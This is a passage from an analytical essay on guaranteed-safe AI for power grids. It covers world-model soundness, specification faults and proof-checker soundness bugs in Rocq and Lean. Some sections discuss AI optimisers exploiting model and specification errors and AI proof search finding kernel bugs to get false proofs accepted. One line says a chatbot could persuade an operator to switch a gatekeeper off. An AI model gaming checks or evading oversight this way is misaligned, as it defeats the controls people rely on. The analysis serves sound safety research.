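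Accurate prediction at Level 1 is not enough to establish safety, although plentiful data make that level tempting. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned models capture correlations, while a safety argument has to establish what happens when conditions change. If human operators always reduce the load on hot afternoons, for example, a network trained on their records may learn that lines rarely overheat in hot weather, and an AI that relies on it may then overload the lines.

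### Imprecise but sound

A sound overapproximation can be vague and still support a proof. Suppose the gatekeeper's model predicts only that a power line will stay below 75°C for the next four seconds. If the line is safe up to 80°C, the AI can prove that its command is safe. If the limit were 70°C, no such proof would exist, and the gatekeeper would drop a command that might have been harmless. The model is dangerous when its prediction is wrong. If the line is safe only up to 80°C but reaches 82°C on a windless afternoon, the gatekeeper will have released a harmful command with a valid proof.

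*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) expresses this requirement in terms of sets. Let Real(x, u) be the states that the real system can reach from starting state x under inputs u, and let Model(x, u) be the states that the model allows. The model is "reachset-conformant" if, for every permitted x and u,

Real(x, u) ⊆ Model(x, u)

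If the world model includes every behavior of the real system, then safety in the model carries over to reality. This inclusion is hard to show for a physical system, because no finite set of measurements covers every starting state and every input.

A model that allows anything to happen is sound but useless. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) likewise notes that an infinite error bound is always correct, so the task is to find a tight one. A grid model that allows for every conceivable storm might make the gatekeeper reject every command. Much of the dispute about guaranteed-safe AI is over which parts of the world have a model that is both sound and tight enough to be useful.

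### How small errors accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at a given step, has a short derivation. Let Cᵢ be the event that the model covers what the real grid does at step i, and suppose that Cᵢ has probability at least 1 − ε whenever the model has covered every earlier step. Multiplying these probabilities gives

P(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

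If all n events occur, the real run is one that the model allows, so the proof applies to it.

With n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.37 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and about 0.99 for ε = 10⁻⁶. A gatekeeper that decides every four seconds takes about eleven hours to complete 10,000 steps.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every model error as a disaster, but it also relies on some optimistic assumptions. The proof must rule out every violation within the model, or the remaining risk has to be added. The value of ε must also hold at each step given the earlier steps. If engineers know only that each step has an overall error probability of ε, the safe general bound is 1 − nε, which is zero in the first example and still 0.99 in the second. They also have to estimate ε, and records of past errors cover only conditions that have already occurred.

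The most doubtful assumption is that ε stays the same once an AI is choosing the actions. Suppose the AI can choose among a million commands, and for one of them the model predicts less heating in a power line than would really occur. A random choice would pick that command one time in a million. But an AI looking for the most profitable way to move power may rank it best, because the error makes the line appear able to carry more than it can. The AI would then choose it every time, even without hostile intent. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with specifications, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally tracks what people want can stop doing so when someone optimises for it.

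Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give an example of an AI that learned to depend on a faulty model. They proved that a car following certain rules on a single-lane road never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. They then trained a neural network to drive in a standard highway simulator. The simulator always gave the car full braking power, although the written specification allowed for weaker brakes, and the cars ahead very rarely braked hard. When the team tested the network with weaker brakes behind a car making an emergency stop, the car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor that replaced any action outside the proved rules, it never crashed. The network's training had given it little reason to leave enough room, so it came to depend on the simulator's flaws without searching for them.

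### Proofs about symbols

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of guaranteed-safe AI, arguing that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. A program is itself symbolic, but a theorem about a physical object such as a battery applies only to a description of it. Dickson could find no formal guarantee about the physical behaviour of any deployed system. Even self-driving cars, which have attracted heavy investment in safety, don't come with a proof that they won't crash.

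Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a model with perfect laws would need data about initial conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

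One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a formal tool to check the landing software. Dickson points out that the resulting guarantee covered only the program, not the landing. He attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

The 20% comes from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), which classified the causes of past losses and did not estimate the risk of any future mission. Its table lists 35 lost craft and attributes six (17%) to software flaws or programming errors. Nine of the 35 never began their own missions, and leaving them out raises the share to 23%. But one of the six losses started with an antenna and another with a gyroscope. The four that began with software or programming make up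 11% of the 35.

So 20% is a fair round figure for the historical share, but a poor estimate of a modern lander's risk, because 71% of the lost probes were Soviet and many failed during launch. In the same table, six losses began with a transistor, a chip or an onboard computer, more than began with software. But in most of these six cases a component broke down, and when a grid gatekeeper breaks down, its backup takes over.

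The Mars example supports Dickson's claim that a proof about software does not guarantee that a mission will succeed. It is weaker evidence against guaranteed-safe AI, because Dalrymple and colleagues add a world model for that reason. To refute them, Dickson would have to show that nobody can build a good enough model of the landing.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then convince people that the model matches reality well enough. He would rather they spent that time on direct threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and explaining why each danger is or isn't serious. He still supports formal verification as one method among several.

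### Abstraction, measurement and short horizons

Ammann's main reply to both critics is that a model can be sound without being exact, and she adds that it can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to model. Representing it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. This shows that a crude abstraction can work well, but not that it is sound. As Ammann acknowledges, the springs came with no certified limit on their error, and a robot that loses an occasional point does no harm.

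She is more convincing on initial conditions. Exact predictions require complete measurements, but a gatekeeper only needs to know that certain quantities will stay within limits. If a thermometer may be wrong by up to 2°C, the AI can prove its command safe for every temperature within 2°C of the reading. The safety guarantee then depends on that error limit. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns that a control guarantee is only as reliable as the state estimate and model assumptions behind it.

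Short horizons also help, because prediction errors grow with time. Suppose a model may misjudge a line's temperature by up to 0.1°C in each four-second step. Over an hour without new measurements, the errors could add up to 90°C. If the gatekeeper measures the line before each decision, the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1°C plus the thermometer's error. Short horizons make each prediction easier, but they don't reduce the number of decisions in a year. If the model has a fixed chance ε of being badly wrong at each step, its chance of avoiding a bad error over n steps is still (1 − ε)ⁿ, even when the gatekeeper checks one step at a time.

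Dalrymple and Ammann both answer the more general objection that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds when the world model is easier to check than the AI. Engineers can test how fast a battery responds, but they can't test a neural network for every plan it might form. The reply fails for a level 1 model, which may be as hard to inspect as the AI itself. In either case, direct threat modelling is necessary, because somebody has to think of a risk, such as a windless afternoon, before the model can allow for it.

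Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every action the gatekeeper might release. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form no human can audit.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Ammann also relies on runtime monitors, which hand control to the backup when measurements contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if developers believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but the actual claim is conditional, and a monitor tests one of its conditions while the system runs.

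Whether the monitor can prevent harm depends first on how quickly the harm happens. A power line may take minutes to overheat, so the monitor can detect that the line is warming faster than predicted and stop the AI. But if one bad command can trip the grid's protective switches within a second, the monitor will detect the error only after the damage has begun.

The backup controller must also work despite the error that triggered it. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the backup can keep the grid stable, but engineers calculate R from a world model. If a firmware update has made the batteries slower than they are in that model, the backup has to use the same slow batteries and may fail from a state in R. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system its own world model with weaker assumptions. The grid's engineers could likewise calculate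 R as if the batteries took two seconds to respond instead of a fifth of a second. This would shrink R and leave the AI less freedom, but the grid could survive the firmware update.

A strict monitor can also raise too many alarms. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator deviated from the model in their proof so often that a full monitor would have disabled their safety shield in most situations. They instead checked only whether the cars were in a state the proof covered, which can miss differences between the simulator and the model in how the cars move.

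A mismatch between the proof and the simulator also doesn't show which one is wrong. The proof ruled out crashes that an emergency stop could not have prevented, but 221 of the team's simulated crashes were of this kind. The simulator was at fault this time, because it calculated motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. The team had found another mismatch by reading the simulator's settings. The simulator's "brake" action lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up.

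### Measured gaps

Some of the best measurements compare a simple model with a detailed simulator, which can repeat a test thousands of times. Sangeerth and colleagues let f(x, u) be the simple model's prediction and f̂(x, u, w) the simulator's result, where w is random noise. They look for a function γ such that, for every state x and input u,

|E f̂(x, u, w) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here E is the average over the noise, and the inequality applies to each state variable separately. The controller then has to work for every average result within γ of the model's prediction.

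An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator had no noise. When the team used it to steer a small simulated robot around obstacles, 44 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. A controller that allowed for the noise had no collisions in 1,000 runs. However, the theorem covers only the average path, with a probability of about 96%, and all the runs began from the same position.

The method may also be hard to scale. The team spent 8.7 hours collecting data for a robot with three state variables. The samples have to cover the whole range of states, so the number needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a power grid has thousands. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) use a neural network to represent the gap and prove limits on it for states outside the training data. They too compare the model with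 a simulator they assume is close to reality.

Omitting one source of noise from a toy robot's world model caused failures in 4.4% of runs, whereas accidental hardware errors would cause the grid gatekeeper to give about two wrong verdicts in a million years. The toy robot is a poor guide to a grid model's failure rate, but the grid model would have to be enormously better than the robot's before accidental hardware errors mattered as much as errors in the model.

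Tests on real robots are more encouraging. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials of a wheeled robot in a laboratory laid out like its simulation. The robot reached its goal in 90.0% of real trials, down from 98.3% in simulation, but its safety rate was nearly the same, at 99.2% in real trials and 99.1% in simulation. The team had made the controller cautious, so sensor noise and delays mostly reduced its performance rather than its safety. A safety rate of 99.2% is still far too low for a grid.

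*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested another physical robot with a verified shield that overrides unsafe actions. The robot completed fewer tasks than in simulation, but the shield remained effective and intervened in 7.8% of steps. The shield's proof applied to the real robot without new verification because it concerned only readings from a laser distance sensor. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping that sensor calibrated, which is much easier to check than a model of the whole building.

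Developers can also test a controller statistically in the environment where it will work. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proves that a larger gap between simulation and reality reduces the safety margin available to such a test, which raises the upper bound on the data it may need. Its experiments were all simulated. As with critical aircraft functions, though, testing can't establish very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that the grid gatekeeper meets its limit of one failure in eight billion decisions, a tester would need about 24 billion decisions without a failure, or 3,000 years of operation. For risks that small, engineers have to rely on conservative models.

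### Where the replies succeed

The replies work best for digital systems. The login gate's world model describes messages, which are already symbols, and its designers can allow for every message that could arrive. Dickson's objection therefore applies mainly to the machine that processes the messages. Because the gap between the world model and reality is so small here, hardware could plausibly be one of the largest gaps left.

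Ammann considers grids a good fit because engineers understand them well and chaotic dynamics don't dominate them. She is probably right about lines and batteries, if the model is conservative and a monitor watches for ageing and changed firmware. Customers are harder to model. A model that includes the possibility of every household switching on its oven at once is sound, but no grid could meet that demand, so the AI could prove nothing useful. Engineers therefore have to assume that the choices of many households average out, which can fail if a price signal, a popular app or an attacker makes them all act together.

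Road traffic is a mixed case. Prebet and colleagues' proof covers anything the other car's engine and brakes permit, and a car that follows the rules can still make progress. But if a model allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the car may have to crawl, so a useful model has to assume something about pedestrians that may turn out to be false.

The critics' case is strongest on biology. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes a narrower test, checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it cross a human cell's outer membrane. This test would wrongly reject some gene therapies, which is acceptable for a conservative model. But it covers only one route to harm, and it would be sound only if biologists knew all the relevant membrane proteins and could predict how they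 interact with the virus.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the original proposal, suggests that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine then needs no model of the human body, although the board still has to decide which sequences are safe.

Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, since natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI in general to argue that they are needed. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could add up, especially if they protect critical infrastructure. That is plausible for attacks that have to get past a proof-checking gatekeeper, but a chatbot could avoid the check by persuading a power grid's operator to switch the gatekeeper off.

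## Whether the specification says what was meant

Even if the grid gatekeeper could perfectly predict the effect of every command, somebody would still have to define which effects are acceptable. A proof can't show that this definition is right, because it takes the definition as its starting point. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does, and points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

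### Three kinds of fault

A specification can be wrong in at least three ways:

- It omits a hazard, as when the grid specification leaves out the transformer that is about to burn.
- It states the wrong property. Engineers want the frequency to stay near 50 hertz at every moment, but their formula limits its average over each minute. Half a minute at 49 hertz and half a minute at 51 average exactly 50, although swings that large can trip the grid's protective switches.
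- It is so weak that a trivial program meets it. Suppose the rule is that whenever the gatekeeper records an overload, it must block any command that would add to it. A gatekeeper that never records overloads obeys this rule perfectly.

The last of these has occurred in software that handled real money. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes a flaw that the company Notional Finance found in January 2022 in one of its smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The flaw would have let someone spend the same money twice. The contract had passed formal verification, but part of its specification was vacuous, so a faulty program could pass.

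The login gate has much less room for such faults. A machine that never lets anyone in would meet the gate's one-sentence specification, but that does no harm to security, and the owner would quickly notice. The definition of a valid credential could also be wrong, for example if it includes the passwords of people who left the company last year. But a reviewer can list the ways a credential stops being valid and check each one against the specification, whereas no one can write a complete list of what might go wrong on a power grid.

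### Goodhart's law and the word "harm"

A small error in a specification, like one in a world model, can matter far more once an AI is choosing the actions. Goodhart's law applies to the averaged frequency, which is a good measure only until someone optimises for it. Under human operators, the average might reflect what engineers want well enough, because the frequency rarely moves far within a minute. But suppose the AI earns money by trading stored energy, and the most profitable plan is to charge the batteries hard for 30 seconds and then discharge them hard for 30 seconds. This plan satisfies the formula, so the AI can prove it acceptable and will choose it every minute, exploiting a flaw that human operators might have run into once in ten years.

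The best plan under a set of limits often lies at one of them, so if engineers have drawn a limit in the wrong place, a good optimiser is likely to end up there. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning. They also require that a specification can be fully satisfied, so that the AI gains nothing by going further. This removes the pressure to overdo the specification itself, but not the pressure from profit, which has no maximum.

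The login gate's software has little to optimise because it can only open a session or refuse. Attackers search for odd inputs that the specification wrongly counts as valid credentials, but the specification is short enough for defenders to check thoroughly first.

"Harm" is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. In some cases, people also disagree about whether someone was harmed. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but applying them still requires a model of what causes what.

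"No entry without credentials" avoids these problems because sessions and credentials are both data on the machine, and a short calculation determines whether a credential matches. The grid is an intermediate case. Engineers can't put "no customer comes to harm" into a formula, so they write a list of measurable limits. Each limit is a proxy that may fail under optimisation, and the list may omit dangers. It helps that they only have to define safety for the whole system, just as engineers can define a collision between cars even though nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

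### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the best direct evidence on where verified software goes wrong. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with each other even when some of them crash. The study examined three with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers, and Chapar stores data with a weaker consistency guarantee.

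The team read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports. They also checked whether bugs in one system occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface with unverified parts | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
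| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers agree, although the team searched for more than eight months and specifically looked there. A one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems, by contrast, contained 12 protocol bugs. The proofs seem to have worked very well for the parts they covered.

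The interface bugs came from false assumptions about the network, the disk and other parts of the proved code's environment, so in the assurance chain they belong mostly to the world-model gap. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers accepted duplicate messages, so an old message arriving a second time could overwrite newer data. Verdi erased its old backup file before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data.

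One of the two specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, the altered server still passed verification. If the requests were bank payments, the altered server could have made a customer pay twice. The developers agreed about the facts but did not consider the missing requirement a bug, because they interpreted the property they had promised differently. The other bug was a check in one of Chapar's example programs that repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail. The three tool bugs were all in software around the verifiers' core, not in the part that reasons about proofs.

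A gatekeeper with a backup controller would keep working despite many of these bugs. Six of the 11 interface bugs only made servers crash or hang, while the other five could produce wrong results. Neither specification bug made the existing servers misbehave, but both would have let a faulty server pass verification, as would two of the tool bugs. Five interface bugs, two specification bugs and two tool bugs could therefore lead to a wrong "accept" or a wrong command.

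Better processors would not have prevented any of the 16 faults. This is good evidence that a proof can leave serious faults outside the hardware, but the count can't be used to compare hardware with the other gaps, because Fonseca and colleagues excluded hardware, operating systems and the verifiers' core from the study.

Three research prototypes are also too few to establish a ranking. Half of the bugs came from Verdi, and without it the count is three at the interface, two in specifications and three in tools. The method probably missed specification bugs, since these don't crash anything. Goldweber and colleagues looked specifically for them in six other verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, and found ten, with at least one in every system. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) searched 794 real programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.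 A manual review of some of the results found five weak specifications, or about one per 241 lines of code.

### Specifications written by AI

Experts wrote most of those specifications by hand. Guaranteed-safe AI would need many more, and AI systems will probably draft them. As AI gets better at proving that code meets its specification, more of the remaining risk comes from errors in the specification itself.

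In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked them to write formal specifications of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. They ran each specification on test cases, including "hacks", inputs that contestants had invented to break each other's programs. For 77.8% of the problems, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test. The figure was 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 21.5% and 25.5% for three open models. More recent models would probably do better.

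Some of these failures are harmless, such as specifications that don't compile or that reject correct answers, but specifications that accept wrong answers are dangerous. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications passed on 76.6% of the problems when the tests included only cases they should accept, and on 57.8% when the tests also included cases they should reject. So for nearly one problem in five, the specification accepted every valid case but also accepted at least one it should have rejected. The model could often solve the problems it specified wrongly. In a sample of 187 such problems, it wrote a correct program for 153.

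Contest problems have unusually precise instructions. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, instead used the entry rules of 96 clinical trials. One AI turned the rules into a formal condition, another read the same text and wrote a program to apply them, and a verifier checked whether the two matched. With the small model GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, they matched for 59% of the trials. With a newer pair of models, they matched for only 34%, and most of the mismatches were direct contradictions, such as different thresholds for the same measurement. Maji told one AI to read the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant, which probably caused some of the disagreement, but a specification has to reconcile those two readings.

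An AI that sees the program before writing the specification may also copy the program's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a program that failed to meet it, without mentioning the failure. A faithful specification should have made verification fail. The models produced one in only about a quarter of 2,709 attempts, though with their reasoning mode switched off. Most of the other attempts were unusable or wrong in ways that still blocked the program. But in 185 attempts, or 7%, the faulty program passed. In 74 of these, the specification was too weak to expose the fault, and in the other 111, the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification.

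One AI could write the code, the specification and the proof for the login gate. If the code accepts expired passwords, the specification might define them as valid, and the proof would then be correct. It is safer to write the specification first and keep it away from whoever writes the code.

### Counterexamples, mutations and human readers

Testing specifications with concrete counterexamples has worked well. Agarwal and colleagues' test cases exposed 191 specifications by GPT-5.3 Codex that compiled but were wrong. When they asked the same model to judge these specifications by reading them, it approved 49. But counterexamples depend on someone thinking of the right case, and Codeforces has unusually many people who compete to do that.

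Mutation testing can automatically find some specifications that are too weak. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) alter a program until they find a version that still passes verification but gives a different answer on some input. One of their programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too big. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a version that always returns zero passes, even though a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 needs 462 more rungs.

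Of 3,910 specifications in two collections, 3,323 (85%) were found to be weak, meaning only that they allow more than one answer. Many of these had earlier been labelled strong, including 19 that people had labelled by hand. But allowing more than one answer is often intended. A grid specification, for example, should permit many safe commands, so an engineer would still have to decide whether each alternative is acceptable.

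Goldweber and colleagues alter the specification instead. If the existing program still satisfies a stricter version, it does something that the original doesn't require, and the developer has to decide whether it should. This warning would be useful before an update removes that behaviour.

Another remedy is to translate the specification back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one AI describes the formal text without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the description with the requirement. Accuracy, averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, rose from 80–84% to 88–93%, depending on the formal language. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the method caught 88% of faulty statements, while a single AI call with the same hints caught 96%. A gatekeeper's designers should prefer false alarms to missed faults.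 The gain in accuracy also shrank with stronger judges, and almost disappeared with the strongest.

Letting the AI revise its work helped only modestly. Wang and colleagues' best procedure, which combined verifier feedback with an AI judge, raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%.

Guaranteed-safe AI relies on people to approve the final specification, and the evidence on how well people judge specifications is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would always make a team of robots win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that the rules allowed a loss, or that no plan could satisfy the rules. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to judge rules valid, so they did well on valid rules but were usually wrong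 about rules that allowed a loss. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident, and presenting the formulas in English made no significant difference.

In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

People seem to do better when they judge examples. Lahiri describes a study in which an AI system showed 15 professional developers inputs for which candidate programs gave different outputs, and asked which outputs they wanted. The share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and tested a different task, but grid engineers could work in a similar way. They would immediately reject a simulated minute in which frequency swings between 49 and 51 hertz, even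 though few would notice that a formula allows this because it averages frequency over a minute.

These remedies are much weaker against omissions. Comparing a specification with the written requirement can't reveal the burning transformer if the requirement also leaves it out, and neither can mutation if the program leaves out transformers too. A simulated example would reveal it only if the simulation included the transformer's temperature. The AI benchmarks don't measure this problem, since they start from a requirement that is assumed to be complete. For the grid, omissions may well be the largest part of the specification gap, and the main defence is still careful thought about what could go wrong by people who know the equipment.

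### Why write the specification down?

Dalrymple and colleagues defend specifications much as they defend world models, by pointing out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do or optimise for. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, for example, the ratings serve as that statement. Like written specifications, ratings contain omissions and mistakes, but nobody can read them as a list of rules.

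Specifications are worth writing down because people can then check them and correct any fault in one place. Siu and colleagues' results show that reading a specification is an unreliable way to check it, but people can also run it on examples, mutate it and publish it for others to attack. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ.

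The argument doesn't show that a written specification will be good enough for the grid. Suppose an AI's first drafts are wrong 22% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's were, and each review catches 90% of the remaining faults. After four reviews, the chance that a fault remains would be about 2 in 100,000. That is still about ten times the chance of a wrong verdict from hardware in a given year, since accidental hardware errors would make the grid gatekeeper give a wrong verdict about twice in a million years. The comparison is rough, because not every fault in a specification leads to harm. But reviewers, like redundant programs, tend to miss the same faults, so four reviews would probably catch fewer than this assumes.

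The login gate's one-sentence specification could be far more reliable than a grid's, because thousands of organisations could use it and report any fault they find. Each grid has its own equipment, so at least part of its specification has to be written from scratch.

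## Whether the verifier can accept a false proof

Even a perfect specification gives no protection if the verifier accepts a false proof that a command meets it. How likely this is depends on the kind of verifier. A proof checker checks each step of a finished proof, an automated solver searches for the answer itself, and a neural-network verifier calculates limits on a network's outputs.

### Why a few hundred lines can be enough

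A program can check one step of a proof just by comparing symbols. For example, anyone who has proved A and that A implies B may conclude B. To check this step, the program looks up the two earlier theorems and compares them. HOL Light, a proof assistant that John Harrison developed in the 1990s, needs only ten rules of this kind and three axioms. Its kernel is about 400 lines of code.

If only the kernel of a proof assistant can create theorems, the rest can be huge and full of bugs without endangering soundness. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, credits Robin Milner with the idea of making the programming language enforce this rule. Lean also stores each proof as data, so anyone can export it and check it with a different program.

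Kernels grow when developers add features. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* compares a 362-line checker for an older theorem prover with a Lean proof checker of over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks systems like Lean and Rocq put too much in the kernel. Their kernels have special rules for complex data types and recursive functions, and a mistake in one of these rules can make the logic contradict itself. In Isabelle and HOL Light, developers build the same features outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, which takes a lot of work.

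Lean's history supports him. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro's paper on verifying a Lean checker, developers added large-number arithmetic and nested data types to the kernel for Lean 4, partly for speed, and "some soundness bugs crept in".

### Bugs in Rocq and Lean

The *critical-bugs.md* file for Coq (now Rocq) lists 49 critical bugs that its developers fixed over about two decades and six that they had not fixed by version 8.20. Nineteen of the 49 were in the fast evaluators that decide whether two expressions have the same value. One evaluator confused the cases of any data type with more than 256 cases, and another could treat True and False as the same thing.

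In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* described a newer flaw in Rocq, which sorts types into levels, called universes, to prevent paradoxes. A user could make Rocq stop enforcing the order of two levels and then prove False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Rocq's report on the proof's assumptions still showed no problem. Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026) lists the flaw as closed in October, with Rocq 9.3.0.

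In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted the false proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. De Moura (2026) explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When one data type is nested inside another, Lean's kernel builds a helper definition. Some parameters disappeared from the helper, so the kernel never checked them, and a meaningless expression there went undetected. Nanoda did check those parameters, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let the expression through.

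De Moura's team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) acknowledges that until then the trick worked even through comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

People soon found more bugs, many of them with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one that the developers had fixed a few days before the Collatz report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a specialised AI to find several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove False, which were found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of these false proofs.

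Another of the three was an error in memory management, not logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory, and it kept that count in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its maximum, making the kernel reuse memory that was still in use. Lean's developers also stopped supporting older versions of an outside arithmetic library because the library's bugs could make Lean produce unsound results.

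All these Lean bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing an ordinary proof would be very unlikely to trigger one. But the grid gatekeeper receives its proofs from an untrusted AI, which might construct such input.

### AI search as an adversary

Ammann predicted this pressure in ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, warning that AI-driven proof search "will relentlessly find any corner cases" in proof checkers. This could happen even if the AI isn't hostile. If an honest proof takes a million steps and a kernel bug allows a false proof in ten steps, a search for any proof the checker will accept may well find the false one first. The £20 million call lists verifying the proof checkers themselves as one of its four areas of particular interest.

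The summer's bugs confirm that AI can find such flaws when asked. It is less clear whether AI systems will exploit them without being asked. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. One bettor in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects it to happen, because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat and theorem proving is an attractive subject for it. He adds that OpenAI's models may have found some of their bugs by accident during other work.

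A gatekeeper's designers should adopt the pessimist's view, because the AI can submit a proof at each of about 7.9 million decisions a year and can reuse a successful trick until somebody notices.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Developers can respond by proving that the checker is sound. Breitner first tried to build a Lean checker that would justify each step in a simpler system based on set theory, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker whose soundness proof covers every possible run. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, states the theorem that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. False has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, the kind behind the Collatz "disproof".

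The extra safety did not slow checking. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

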